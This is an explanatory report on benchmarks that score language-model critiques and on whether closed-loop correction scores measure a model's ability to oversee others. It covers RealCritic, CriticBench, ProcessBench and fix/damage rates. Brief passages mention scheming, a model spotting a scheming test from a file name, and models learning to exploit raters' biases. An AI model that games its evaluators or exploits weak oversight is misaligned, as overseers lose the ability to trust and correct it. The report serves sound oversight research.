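# Closed-loop evaluation of language-model critiques: can a critique's usefulness measure the ability to oversee other models?

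## Critiques and the oversight of capable models

Large language models can assess answers as well as write them. In research on these models, a critique is a written assessment of an answer, in which the critic explains what is wrong, where and why, or concludes that nothing is wrong. The critic is usually either a second model or the model that gave the answer. Much of this research aims to improve answers, since a model that learns where it went wrong can try to correct the mistake. Critiques might also help people supervise models whose work they can no longer check on their own. It is fairly easy to measure whether a critique led to a better answer, but harder to know whether that measurement reflects how well a model would oversee another.

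### Why people want help with checking

Some AI-written work already arrives about as fast as people can read it, or faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and human review will become the bottleneck if engineers cannot keep pace. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work that experts cannot understand. They cite an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who wrote that there was no choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's output.

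Mathematical proofs can be hard to check even when the reader has enough time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written preprints. The next day it withdrew three because of a single sign error and revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Errors like this are easy to overlook. Earlier in the year several AI systems had attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes how models can bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. OpenAI, whose model tried all ten, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Even experts can struggle. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians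 in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found one of the October papers unintelligible, although it dealt with one of his favourite problems.

A proof is either valid or not, but in much other research nobody can specify exactly what a good result would look like. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks of this sort on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. They expect AI-written mistakes on such tasks to be harder to spot than human ones. Training a model on human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that people do not notice. Models also make mistakes that people are unlikely to make. For example, an agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Some arguments may also be too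 difficult for any human to understand.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers also use the term for the methods meant to solve this problem. Bodkin and colleagues recount that Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues framed it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both difficulties remain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes human supervision as failing to scale when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

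Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which only works if the raters can tell good answers from bad. A rater who does not check carefully may teach a model to give answers that look right but are flawed in ways that exploit the rater's biases. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI raised this worry in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) and proposed giving raters written critiques to help them. Their proposal assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. In code, the usual example, someone who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once a critic has pointed to the line. Critiques help little on tasks where they are as hard to assess as the answer.

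A model can also take over part of the rater's job. In Constitutional AI, a training method (Bai and colleagues, 2022), people write principles and a model uses them to give feedback on answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the written principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) suggested that a capable critic could serve as an evaluator and provide a training signal for other models or for itself. They also noted the concern that people have less oversight of a model that improves itself this way. If nobody reads the individual critiques, a weakness in the critic can pass into any model that developers train with them.

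### A worked example

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of the same name, includes an example in which a model had to work out how many lawns three men could mow together in two hours. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn takes 24. The model divided 120 minutes by each man's time and got 2.5, 2.5 and 5. It then rounded each 2.5 down to 2, reasoning that an unfinished lawn does not count, and answered 9.

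The researchers then gave the model this solution to check. It marked the division as correct but the rounding as wrong, because the three men mow at the same time and each man's partial progress counts towards the total. It marked the solution as incorrect, placed the first error in step 3, and reworked the problem from there. Together the men mow 1/48 + 1/48 + 1/24 = 1/12 of a lawn per minute, or 10 lawns in 120 minutes.

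The *critic* is the model that examines an answer. The substance of its critique here is the objection to the rounding. Its *verdict* is its yes-or-no judgement on whether the original answer is correct, and in this example the verdict is "incorrect". The *reviser* is the model that rewrites the answer after reading the critique, and the new answer, 10, is the *correction*. One model played both roles in this example, but two different models can play them. Terms vary between papers: *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) calls the reviser a "refiner", and *Critique-RL* (2025) calls it an "actor".

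To score corrections across many problems, testers need an *answer key*, the known right answers. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong answers that are right after correction, and the lawn problem would count towards it. The *damage rate* is the share of right answers that are wrong after correction, as would happen if a critic persuaded a reviser to change a correct 10. A high fix rate does not by itself show that the critiques caused the improvement, because a model may improve an answer on a second attempt without any critique. Testers can control for this by measuring such attempts, called *direct revision*. Saunders and colleagues made the same distinction between "direct refinement" and "conditional refinement", in which the reviser has a critique to respond to.

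Tests also differ in whose answer the critic sees and how many rounds of critique there are. In *self-critique*, a model critiques its own answer. In *cross-critique*, it critiques another model's answer. In *iterative critique*, critique and correction repeat over several rounds. The lawn problem uses self-critique, but the instructions describe the solution as a student's, so the model was not told that the solution was its own.

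It seems odd to expect self-critique to succeed, since a model that could detect a flaw would presumably not have produced it, as Luo and colleagues observe. Tang and colleagues add that a model critiquing its own work brings the same knowledge and biases to both tasks. But checking a finished solution is a different task from writing one, and a model may be better at it. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before answering, blur the distinction between writing and checking, since they may review their own steps before anyone sees an answer. This is part of why Tang and colleagues wanted a test of self-critique and of repeated rounds.

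### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop test*, the testers grade the critique or its verdict without using it to change the answer. In one problem from a test of this kind by Luo and colleagues, a shopper buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The answer included the price of both packs and came to 75 cents a razor. The critic pointed out that the second pack was free, calculated 25 cents a razor, and gave the verdict "incorrect", which matched the true label. The score depends on that match, so a critic that blamed the coupon but gave the same verdict would have scored just as well. Luo and colleagues describe their measure as assessing the analysis only implicitly. In other open-loop tests, a person or a strong model reads the critique and grades its content.

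In a *closed-loop test*, a reviser acts on the critique, and the testers grade the critique by the quality of the resulting correction. Suppose the critic of the lawn problem had answered "incorrect" but blamed the division. Its verdict would still have been right, but a reviser that followed its advice would probably not have reached 10. RealCritic is a closed-loop test that checks corrections against an answer key.

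Tang and colleagues took the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" from control theory, which studies how to keep a machine or process in a desired state. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for a set period whatever the temperature of the house. Adding a thermostat closes the loop, because the temperature the boiler produces then determines when it switches on and off.

The analogy to closed-loop control is fairly loose. A thermostat reading changes what the boiler does next, whereas the outcome of a single round of critique and correction changes only the critic's score. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "closed-loop" in something closer to the engineer's sense. A program checks a draft against fixed rules, such as an exact word count, and reports every violation. The model under test, which they call a controller or a reviser, then has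 up to eight attempts to correct the draft. The program's reports are always correct and complete, so any failure must be the reviser's. They chose this design because feedback usually comes from a model that may be mistaken, and a bad correction could then result from either poor feedback or the reviser's failure to act on it.

A good correction is similarly ambiguous. The critique may have led the reviser to the right answer, or the reviser may have been able to find it without the critique.

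### What an overseer has to do

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, and explain it well enough for someone else to act on it. Explaining a fault is a separate skill from noticing it. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to judge whether an answer contains any flaw and to write a critique of it as two distinct tasks, because a model might detect a flaw that it cannot explain to a person. An overseer also has to leave sound work alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics sometimes invent problems, and a reviewer who raises constant false alarms wastes time and may spoil good work. Finally, an overseer has to do all this when nobody knows the right answer, because people need an overseer much less when they already have the answer.

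The tests differ in how much of this they could observe, even in principle.

| What an overseer has to do | Open-loop: check the verdict | Open-loop: grade the critique | Closed-loop: check the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, from answers that go from wrong to right |
| Locate the fault | Only if the critic must also name the faulty step | Yes, if the grader knows where it is | Indirectly; a reviser can start afresh and never use the location |
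| Explain it so that another can act | No | As the grader's opinion | Yes, if the reviser is another model that needed the help |
| Leave sound work alone | Yes, on answers that were right | Yes, if the grader can recognise an invented fault | Yes, by the damage rate, unless the reviser ignores false alarms |
| Do so when nobody knows the answer | No | As far as the grader can judge unaided | Not with an answer key |

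The last row needs careful interpretation because testers who rely on an answer key can only use problems that somebody has already solved. The critic doesn't see the key, so each problem is still open to it, but critics may behave differently on problems that no one has been able to solve.

The entry for explanation matters most for the comparison, because a closed-loop test adds the step of acting on a critique. In the lawn example, the same model explained the mistake and corrected it, so nobody else had to understand the explanation. An engineer who reads a critique of ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code cannot rewrite the program to check whether the critic was right, so she has to decide from the critique whether to approve the change. A closed-loop score might still predict how well a critic would serve her, if good corrections and oversight require largely the same abilities. But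 it might mainly reflect how well the models solve problems. Does a high closed-loop score show that a model can notice, locate and explain faults in another's work, and leave sound work alone, when nobody has the answer?

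## Tests that judge a critique on its own

The quickest way to grade a critique is to check only whether its verdict is right. To learn more, testers have to read the critique or require the critic to say where the answer first goes wrong.

### Matching the verdict to the truth

Two benchmarks are called CriticBench, and both score a critique's verdict on whether an answer is right. Luo and colleagues built the first in 2023 from three existing datasets: grade-school maths (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Google's PaLM-2 models answered each question many times, and the researchers selected about 3,000 right and wrong answers. Where they could, they chose wrong answers that the models gave often, because these are more likely to fool a critic.

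Luo and colleagues left the critic's analysis out of the score because they thought the verdict could stand in for it. Models that reason soundly also tend to reach the right final answer. The research they cite is about models solving problems, where it is usually hard to reach the right answer by luck, but a verdict has only two possible values, so a critic that guesses will be right about half the time. Most critics of the time did little better than that. Among the models without further training to follow instructions, only the largest PaLM-2 clearly beat guessing on the maths and misconceptions tests, and it reached just 54% on code.

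Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) published the second *CriticBench*, which has 3,825 cases. They also measured how well models corrected answers, but Tang and colleagues point out that the correction results did not affect the critique scores.

### How often a right verdict comes with a poor critique

Tang and colleagues tested how well a critique's verdict reflects the rest of the critique. They took 100 problems from the second CriticBench, all originally from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, critiqued an attempted solution to each one. STEM graduate students compared each critique with the attempt and the correct solution, and decided whether one specific accusation against the critique was true. The critique counted as poor if the accusation was true and good otherwise.

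Each of the four combinations of answer and verdict had its own accusation. If the critic had rejected a wrong answer, the accusation was that its analysis had missed the real error. If it had accepted a correct answer, the accusation was that it had still claimed to find an error in one of the steps. If its verdict was wrong, the critic was accused of contradicting itself, either by accepting a wrong answer while pointing out an error in it or by rejecting a correct answer while confirming every step.

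| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| All | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

About 32% of the critiques with a right verdict were poor (26.0 out of 81.3). Of the poor critiques, 86% had a right verdict (26.0 out of 30.1), so a test that scores verdicts would have counted them as good. Tang and colleagues write that "about 30% of low-quality critiques" pass as high-quality, but this does not match their table, in which roughly 30% of all critiques were poor.

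The 86% depends heavily on the accusations used for critiques with wrong verdicts. A critic that overlooked an error, approved every step and accepted the wrong answer had not contradicted itself, so its critique counted as good. This explains why critiques with a wrong verdict counted as good more often (78%) than critiques with a right one (68%). If every critique with a wrong verdict counted as poor, the 86% would fall to 58%. The 32% would not change, so it is the safer figure to use.

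The figure is still rough. The percentages are not whole numbers, so they cannot come from 100 judgements, but they fit 123, split into 68, 32, 18 and 5. If so, 100 critiques had a right verdict and 32 of those were poor, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 42%. All the critiques came from one model, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often the graders agreed. The study is good evidence that right verdicts often come with bad reasons, but the rate could be quite different for another critic.

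### Grading the text

A grader who reads the whole critique can catch bad reasons if they can recognise them. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a strong model instead. Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2023) and Auto-J (Li and colleagues, 2023) are models trained to write critiques. In their evaluations, GPT-4 compared their critiques with those of other models. This method needs no answer key, so it also works for open-ended questions. The test sets were small, with 352 cases for Shepherd and 232 for Auto-J.

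A comparison like this depends on how reliable the judge is. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 is an unreliable judge of critiques. It also describes Auto-J as trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote, so GPT-4 may favour Auto-J's critiques because they resemble its own.

Their solution was to give the judge a good critique to compare against. GPT-4 drafted these reference critiques, and human experts reviewed and revised them. For maths and code, GPT-4 had the right answers when it wrote the drafts. When GPT-4 later graded a new critique out of 10, it treated the reference as an 8. The benchmark covers nine kinds of task, including translation, summarising, general chat, maths and programming.

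Lan and colleagues then compared the judge's scores with those of human experts, using a rank correlation on which 100 means that both ranked the critiques identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 66 with the references and 47 without them, while the average human reached 79. Much of the judge's reliability therefore depends on the references. The judge would have to work without them on tasks where nobody can write a trustworthy reference, and overseers of very capable models may often face such tasks.

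In this test, GPT-4 drafted the references, graded the critiques and was the highest-scoring critic, at 7.84 for its feedback on single answers. The experts' revisions should have reduced any bias in its favour but may not have removed it.

Grading the text of a critique provides information that a verdict cannot. When human annotators sorted the flaws in the models' critiques, the most common were missed errors and missing or poor suggestions for revision. Critiques of high-quality answers also scored lower on average than critiques of low-quality ones, at 4.66 compared with 5.14. Annotators classed 48% of the errors in high-quality answers as subtle, meaning hard to spot, compared with 9% in low-quality answers. Maths and code were harder to critique, with an average score of 3.19, compared with 4.92 for the language tasks.

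### Naming the first wrong step

Testers can also check a critic's reasons without grading prose, by requiring it to name the first step that contains an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with 3,400 maths solutions, ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. In one, a model has to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. It correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), leaving out a minus sign on the right-hand side. A critic that rejected the solution but blamed the subtraction instead of this step would get no credit.

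Later steps do not count, because it is often unclear whether to call them wrong. A step can follow perfectly well from a false premise. If every step is sound, the critic has to say so, and the score combines performance on both kinds of solution:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

Here E is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic finds the first error, and C is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A critic that accepts everything has a C of 100% but an E of 0, so its F1 is 0. The same critic would score 50% on a test that checked only whether it judged each solution sound or flawed, if half the solutions were flawed.

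Zheng and colleagues found that many solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A test that judges solutions only by their final answers will therefore mark a critic wrong for correctly rejecting one of these solutions. In the human check of CriticBench, too, some critiques that counted as poor for finding an error in a "correct" solution may have found a real one.

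The labels were difficult to produce. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more marked it if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed or, in rare cases, because the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases that experts find hard to judge.

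Among 2024 critics, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. On the MATH problems, o1-mini scored 88.9 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the only critic in CriticBench's human check, scored 61.8. A critic as good as o1-mini at finding the error would probably have given bad reasons for a right verdict less often.

Zheng and colleagues also tested *process reward models*, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Some were trained on labels that treat a step as good if it tends to lead to the right final answer. One of these, Math-Shepherd, scored 23.8 on Omni-MATH, while a model trained on human labels for each step scored 44.3. Detailed labels still mattered in the experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), where a model with large-scale training on individual steps had the best overall result on ProcessBench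 and a model trained on automatically inferred labels did very badly.

Errors in ProcessBench tend to occur early, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) largely rules out doing well by always guessing an early step. On flawed solutions from three of the benchmark's four sets, the best strategy based on position alone found the first error about 19% to 23% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, found it in 52% of the grade-school solutions, 38% of those from MATH and 33% of those from Omni-MATH.

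A later test, PRMBench (Song and colleagues, 2025), extends the task by requiring critics to find every wrong step, not just the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). Other researchers insert errors themselves, so they know exactly where the first error is without a panel of experts. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) uses a model to add specific types of error to correct reasoning, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) includes a medical test with 225 original chains of reasoning and 225 corrupted copies. However, inserted errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own.

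The hardest versions use records of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest critic, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. This is probably because one early mistake causes many later ones, which are easier to notice than the first. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and none located failures consistently well. On software engineering tasks, the two open-weight models identified the exact location of the failure in 17.9% and 19.1% of cases, and the proprietary models did about as poorly.

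The same models were much better at telling whether a run contained an error at all, with standard F1 scores (which balance missed errors against false alarms) of about 70% on software engineering and 88% on command-line tasks. Longer runs made failures harder to locate, but did not consistently make them harder to detect. A test that scored only whether the models detected an error would have missed most of their weakness at locating it.

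### The case for open-loop tests

Open-loop scores would be of little use if highly rated critiques did not help anyone improve an answer. Lan and colleagues tested whether such critiques help by giving two revisers feedback from three sources. The table shows the results for maths and code, where the researchers could check the corrections automatically.

| Source of the feedback | Rating of the feedback | Right after revision by InternLM2-20B-Chat | Right after revision by Llama2-70B-Chat |
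|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 2.24 | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 7.53 | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Human-checked references | 8.00 | 50.5% | 42.3% |

Both revisers did better with higher-rated feedback, so the ratings ranked the three sources correctly, but they were a poor guide to how much each source would help. Corrections improved by only 3 and 7 percentage points when the rating rose by more than five points from the lowest-rated source to the middle one, but by 40 and 30 when it rose another half point to the highest-rated source. Some of that larger gain may have come from the answer key, because GPT-4 had the right answers when it drafted the references, which may therefore have contained more information than a critic could have worked out from the problem. Three sources are also too few to establish a general rule, and well-rated critiques may not help every reviser.

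Lan and colleagues averaged the results of many models on maths and code. The models' revisions were right 14.4% of the time with no feedback, 13.0% with their own feedback and 43.7% with human-checked feedback. On the language tasks, where GPT-4 graded the revisions out of 10, the models' own feedback helped slightly, raising the average from 5.16 to 5.48.

Open-loop tests also avoid the ambiguity that a reviser introduces. The failures that the *CriticEval* annotators recorded included revisions that did not follow the feedback's suggestions, and a closed-loop test would count some of those failures against the critic. A critic's verdict on an answer depends only on the critic, and it is easy to check once somebody has labelled the answers.

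Verdicts can also be useful when no answer is revised. Luo and colleagues had models answer each maths problem 64 times, reject the answers they judged to be wrong when they were unsure of the result, and take a majority vote among the rest. This raised PaLM-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.3% with ordinary voting to 92.7%. Someone deciding only whether to accept a piece of work needs a similar verdict from a critic.

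### Why one critic can get very different scores

A verdict score depends on which answers the critic has to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge their own and one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They recorded separately how often each critic accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it in 64 attempts each.

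Critics accepted right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but their ability to reject wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a critic whose own solution is wrong may reject a correct answer. In GPT-4o's critiques, they found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems. Open-loop tests therefore do not fully separate checking from solving, even without a reviser.

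The ability of the model that wrote the answer had a larger effect on whether critics caught errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once, so the gap was not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic errors. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which left fewer obvious signs. This fits the finding in *CriticEval* that better answers contain subtler errors.

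Better problem-solvers were generally better critics, but how much better depended on the problem. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, on which guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the critic's problem-solving ability. On hard maths problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard verbal reasoning some critics did worse than guessing. On easy problems, critics that could already solve about 90% of them became much more accurate with small further improvements in problem-solving.

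Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as critics that filter out wrong answers. When a strong model had written the answers, neither critic raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points, and the better critic had little advantage.

These were mostly models that had not been trained to reason at length. The researchers ran the same tests on two versions of Qwen3 that had been trained to do so, and both were better at catching errors on easier problems. Both still caught fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answer. People will most want help overseeing models that are stronger than the critic, and testing a critic on weaker models' answers is likely to overstate how well it can do this.

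## How a closed-loop benchmark is built and scored

Like a verdict score, a closed-loop score depends on which answers the critic judges, but it also depends on how well the reviser can solve the problems. Both effects are clear in RealCritic, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues.

### The problems, the prompt and the score

RealCritic has 2,093 items from eight existing test sets. Five contain maths problems with free-form answers, from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). The other three (ARC, GPQA and MMLU-STEM) contain multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. Each item pairs a problem with a language model's attempt to solve it. Of the attempts, 1,044 reach the right answer and 1,049 a wrong one. A program checks the corrections, so nobody has to read the critiques.

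The critic receives the problem, the attempted solution, and instructions to check the solution step by step, stop at the first error, and correct the solution from that point. If the critic finds no error, the original answer stands. The critic gives its verdict, explanation and corrected answer in a single output, but only the final answer affects the score. In the lawn-mowing problem, the critic would have earned the same credit for reaching 10 even if it had written nonsense about the rounding.

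In symbols, let xᵢ be a problem, yᵢ its right answer and sᵢ the solution under examination. The model M reads xᵢ and sᵢ and produces a critique cᵢ and a final answer aᵢ. Over N problems, the score is

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = yᵢ]

where 1[aᵢ = yᵢ] is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. In other words, the score is the share of final answers that are right. The formula is the same in all three modes, which differ in what the model reads and in the natural starting point for comparison.

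| Mode | What the model reads besides the problem | Starting point for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Its own solution | The model's accuracy before the critique |
| Cross-critique | A solution from the benchmark's fixed set | The share of supplied answers that are right, about 50% |
| Iterative critique, round *t* | The solution and all critiques and corrections from rounds 1 to *t* − 1 | The score after round *t* − 1 |

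Each round after the first starts with a prompt asking the model to review its work again. From the second round on, the model is critiquing its own latest answer, so iterative critique becomes a form of self-critique even when the original solution came from another source.

Every critic gets the same prompts, but models may react to them differently. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the wording made a large difference to one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. When the researchers simply asked it the question again, it corrected 29.3% of its wrong answers and made 9.1% of its right ones wrong, on average over three test sets. When they told it to look for errors, it corrected 48.7% of its wrong answers but made 32.2% of its right ones wrong.

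Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared five wordings of the revision prompt on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The 11 models revised the same initial answers under each wording, and average accuracy fell every time. It fell least with a neutral prompt. More forceful instructions to switch answers produced more additional errors than additional corrections. A RealCritic score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a prompt that makes a model too ready to find errors will make it look like a poor critic.

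### Criticising and solving in one output

A model can do well on RealCritic without using the supplied solutions. If it ignores them, solves each problem from scratch, and is right 80% of the time, its cross-critique score will be 80%. Only about half of the supplied answers were right, so this looks like an improvement of about 30 points, although the model has criticised nothing. In self-critique the same approach would gain nothing on average, because the model's first answers were also right 80% of the time. A cross-critique score is therefore hard to interpret without the critic's own accuracy on the same problems.

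Tang and colleagues anticipated that a model might skip the critique, so they had another model check whether the outputs followed the instructions. People reviewed 100 samples and found that 98 complied, so the researchers did not make the check mandatory. With a sample of that size, the true share of outputs breaking the rules could be as high as about 7%, which would still be too little to change the scores much.

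But the check only covers what the critic wrote. A reasoning model can solve the problem in its hidden reasoning, compare its result with the supplied answer, and then write a critique that follows every instruction and attributes any disagreement to a plausible step. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the critics in RealCritic, hides its reasoning from users. Human examiners often check answers this way too, and it isn't cheating, but it only works on problems the critic can solve. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this method even in GPT-4o's written critiques.

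A model can be prompted to write only a critique. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the critic is prompted to list demonstrable errors and not to produce a new answer, so the correction has to come from a later step. Another model could therefore use the critique. But the critic can still solve the problem without writing out its answer, and if the same model then writes the correction, the score still depends on its ability to solve the problem.

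Revising an answer can also give much the same result as answering again from scratch. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models answer four-option maths questions and then reconsider their answers. For four of the models, reconsidering gave no significant improvement over answering again, and for the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was slightly but significantly worse. Human annotators following the same procedure improved from 83% to 88% on average. Despite the similar accuracy, the models may have drawn on their first answers when reconsidering, since Tao and colleagues found that models could detect some of their own errors on these questions.

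Detecting an error and repairing it are separate steps, and a single score combines them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets out the relationship for a system that rewrites an answer only after flagging it:

fix rate = share of wrong answers flagged × share of those repaired

damage rate = share of right answers flagged × share of those broken by the rewrite

A fix rate of 40% could come from a critic that notices 80% of errors and repairs half of them, or from one that notices half and repairs 80% of those. A closed-loop score would rank the two equally, although the second is the better problem-solver and the first would be much more useful to an engineer who only needs to know which changes to hold back. A model that lacks the knowledge to repair an answer can get better at noticing errors without any gain in accuracy.

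The product formula does not hold if a model changes answers it never flagged. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors and corrected 29.1%, so most of its corrections must have been to answers it had not flagged. In RealCritic, too, a critic may correct an answer without having found the error.

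### Choosing the solutions

Tang and colleagues collected solutions from several models. They took wrong answers from the strongest model that had failed on a problem and right answers from the weakest model that had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models leave fewer obvious signs of a mistake, so these wrong answers are harder to catch. A weak model's right answer may be clumsy enough to make a critic suspicious. The benchmark is therefore harder than one with randomly chosen solutions, which is an advantage if the aim is to learn about overseeing capable models.

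The way RealCritic selects solutions also reverses a useful clue. Work by a stronger writer is usually more likely to be right, but in RealCritic the wrong solutions come disproportionately from strong models and the right ones from weak models. A critic that is more inclined to accept polished work will therefore do worse on this benchmark than in practice. Training a critic on data selected this way might also teach it to treat good writing as a sign of error.

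A strong model's errors may be hard to fix as well as hard to spot. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* compared how often three models fixed their own errors. The strongest, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. One likely reason is that a strong model solves the easier problems, so its errors are on harder ones. The DeepSeek model got only 6% of its answers wrong, so its 16.7% must be based on few errors unless the test was very large.

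Two of the models that supplied solutions, Qwen2.5-72B and the large LLaMA-3.1 model, were also among the critics. They sometimes critiqued their own solutions, so their cross-critique scores are partly self-critique scores. The overlap probably affects the wrong answers most, because the selection rule favours wrong answers from strong models and right answers from weak ones. If Qwen2.5-72B supplied a wrong answer to a problem, it may well fail again as a critic for the same reason. A critic that supplied no solutions does not have this handicap. Excluding each critic's own solutions from its score would solve the problem, though the critics would then be scored on slightly different sets.

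The even split between right and wrong answers applies only to the benchmark as a whole. On ARC, 179 answers were right and 84 were wrong. A critic that fixes 40% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones would gain about 6 points on that mix, compared with 15 points on an even split. Scores from different test sets can therefore differ even if the critic fixes and damages answers at the same rates on all of them.

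### Fixes, damage and the starting accuracy

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *f* the fix rate and *d* the damage rate. The share of wrong answers is then 1 − *p*. Correction adds a fraction *f* of these to the right answers and removes a fraction *d* of the answers that were already right, so

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pd*

Suppose a critic has *f* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1. If it reviews 100 answers of which 50 are right, it fixes 20 of the 50 wrong answers and damages 5 of the 50 right ones, for a gain of 15 points. If 90 of the 100 are right, it fixes 4 of the 10 wrong answers and damages 9 of the 90 right ones, for a loss of 5 points. The critic is equally good in both cases, and the results differ only because more of the answers were right to begin with in the second.

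RealCritic's cross-critique and self-critique modes can start with different shares of correct answers. In cross-critique, about half of the answers are right, whichever model critiques them. In self-critique, the share is the model's own accuracy, which may be 90% or more on an easy test set. A critic that corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at fixed rates can therefore raise the score in cross-critique and lower it in self-critique. This pattern alone does not show that a model has trouble finding its own mistakes.

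Correction breaks even when (1 − *p*)*f* = *pd*, which is the same as

*f*/*d* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, the fix rate only has to exceed the damage rate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the requirement grows quickly as initial accuracy rises. The fix rate has to be 3 times the damage rate when 75% of answers start out right, and 19 times when 95% do. At 95%, a critic that damages more than about 5% of right answers will lower accuracy even if it fixes every error. Liu and Meng independently arrived at the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, as a rule for deciding when another round is worthwhile.

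A critic that approves everything changes no answers, so *f* = 0 and *d* = 0. It scores about 50% in cross-critique. In self-critique it scores the model's original accuracy, which is higher than the score of any critic that lowers accuracy. It would score 0 on ProcessBench.

In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision. The model had to output either "keep" or "change", and the system kept the old answer if it output neither. The model answered "keep" for 869 problems, and the default kept the old answer for another 432. The remaining 18 answers went through a different procedure. Many corrections offset by as many new errors would also have left accuracy unchanged, and only the individual records ruled this out.

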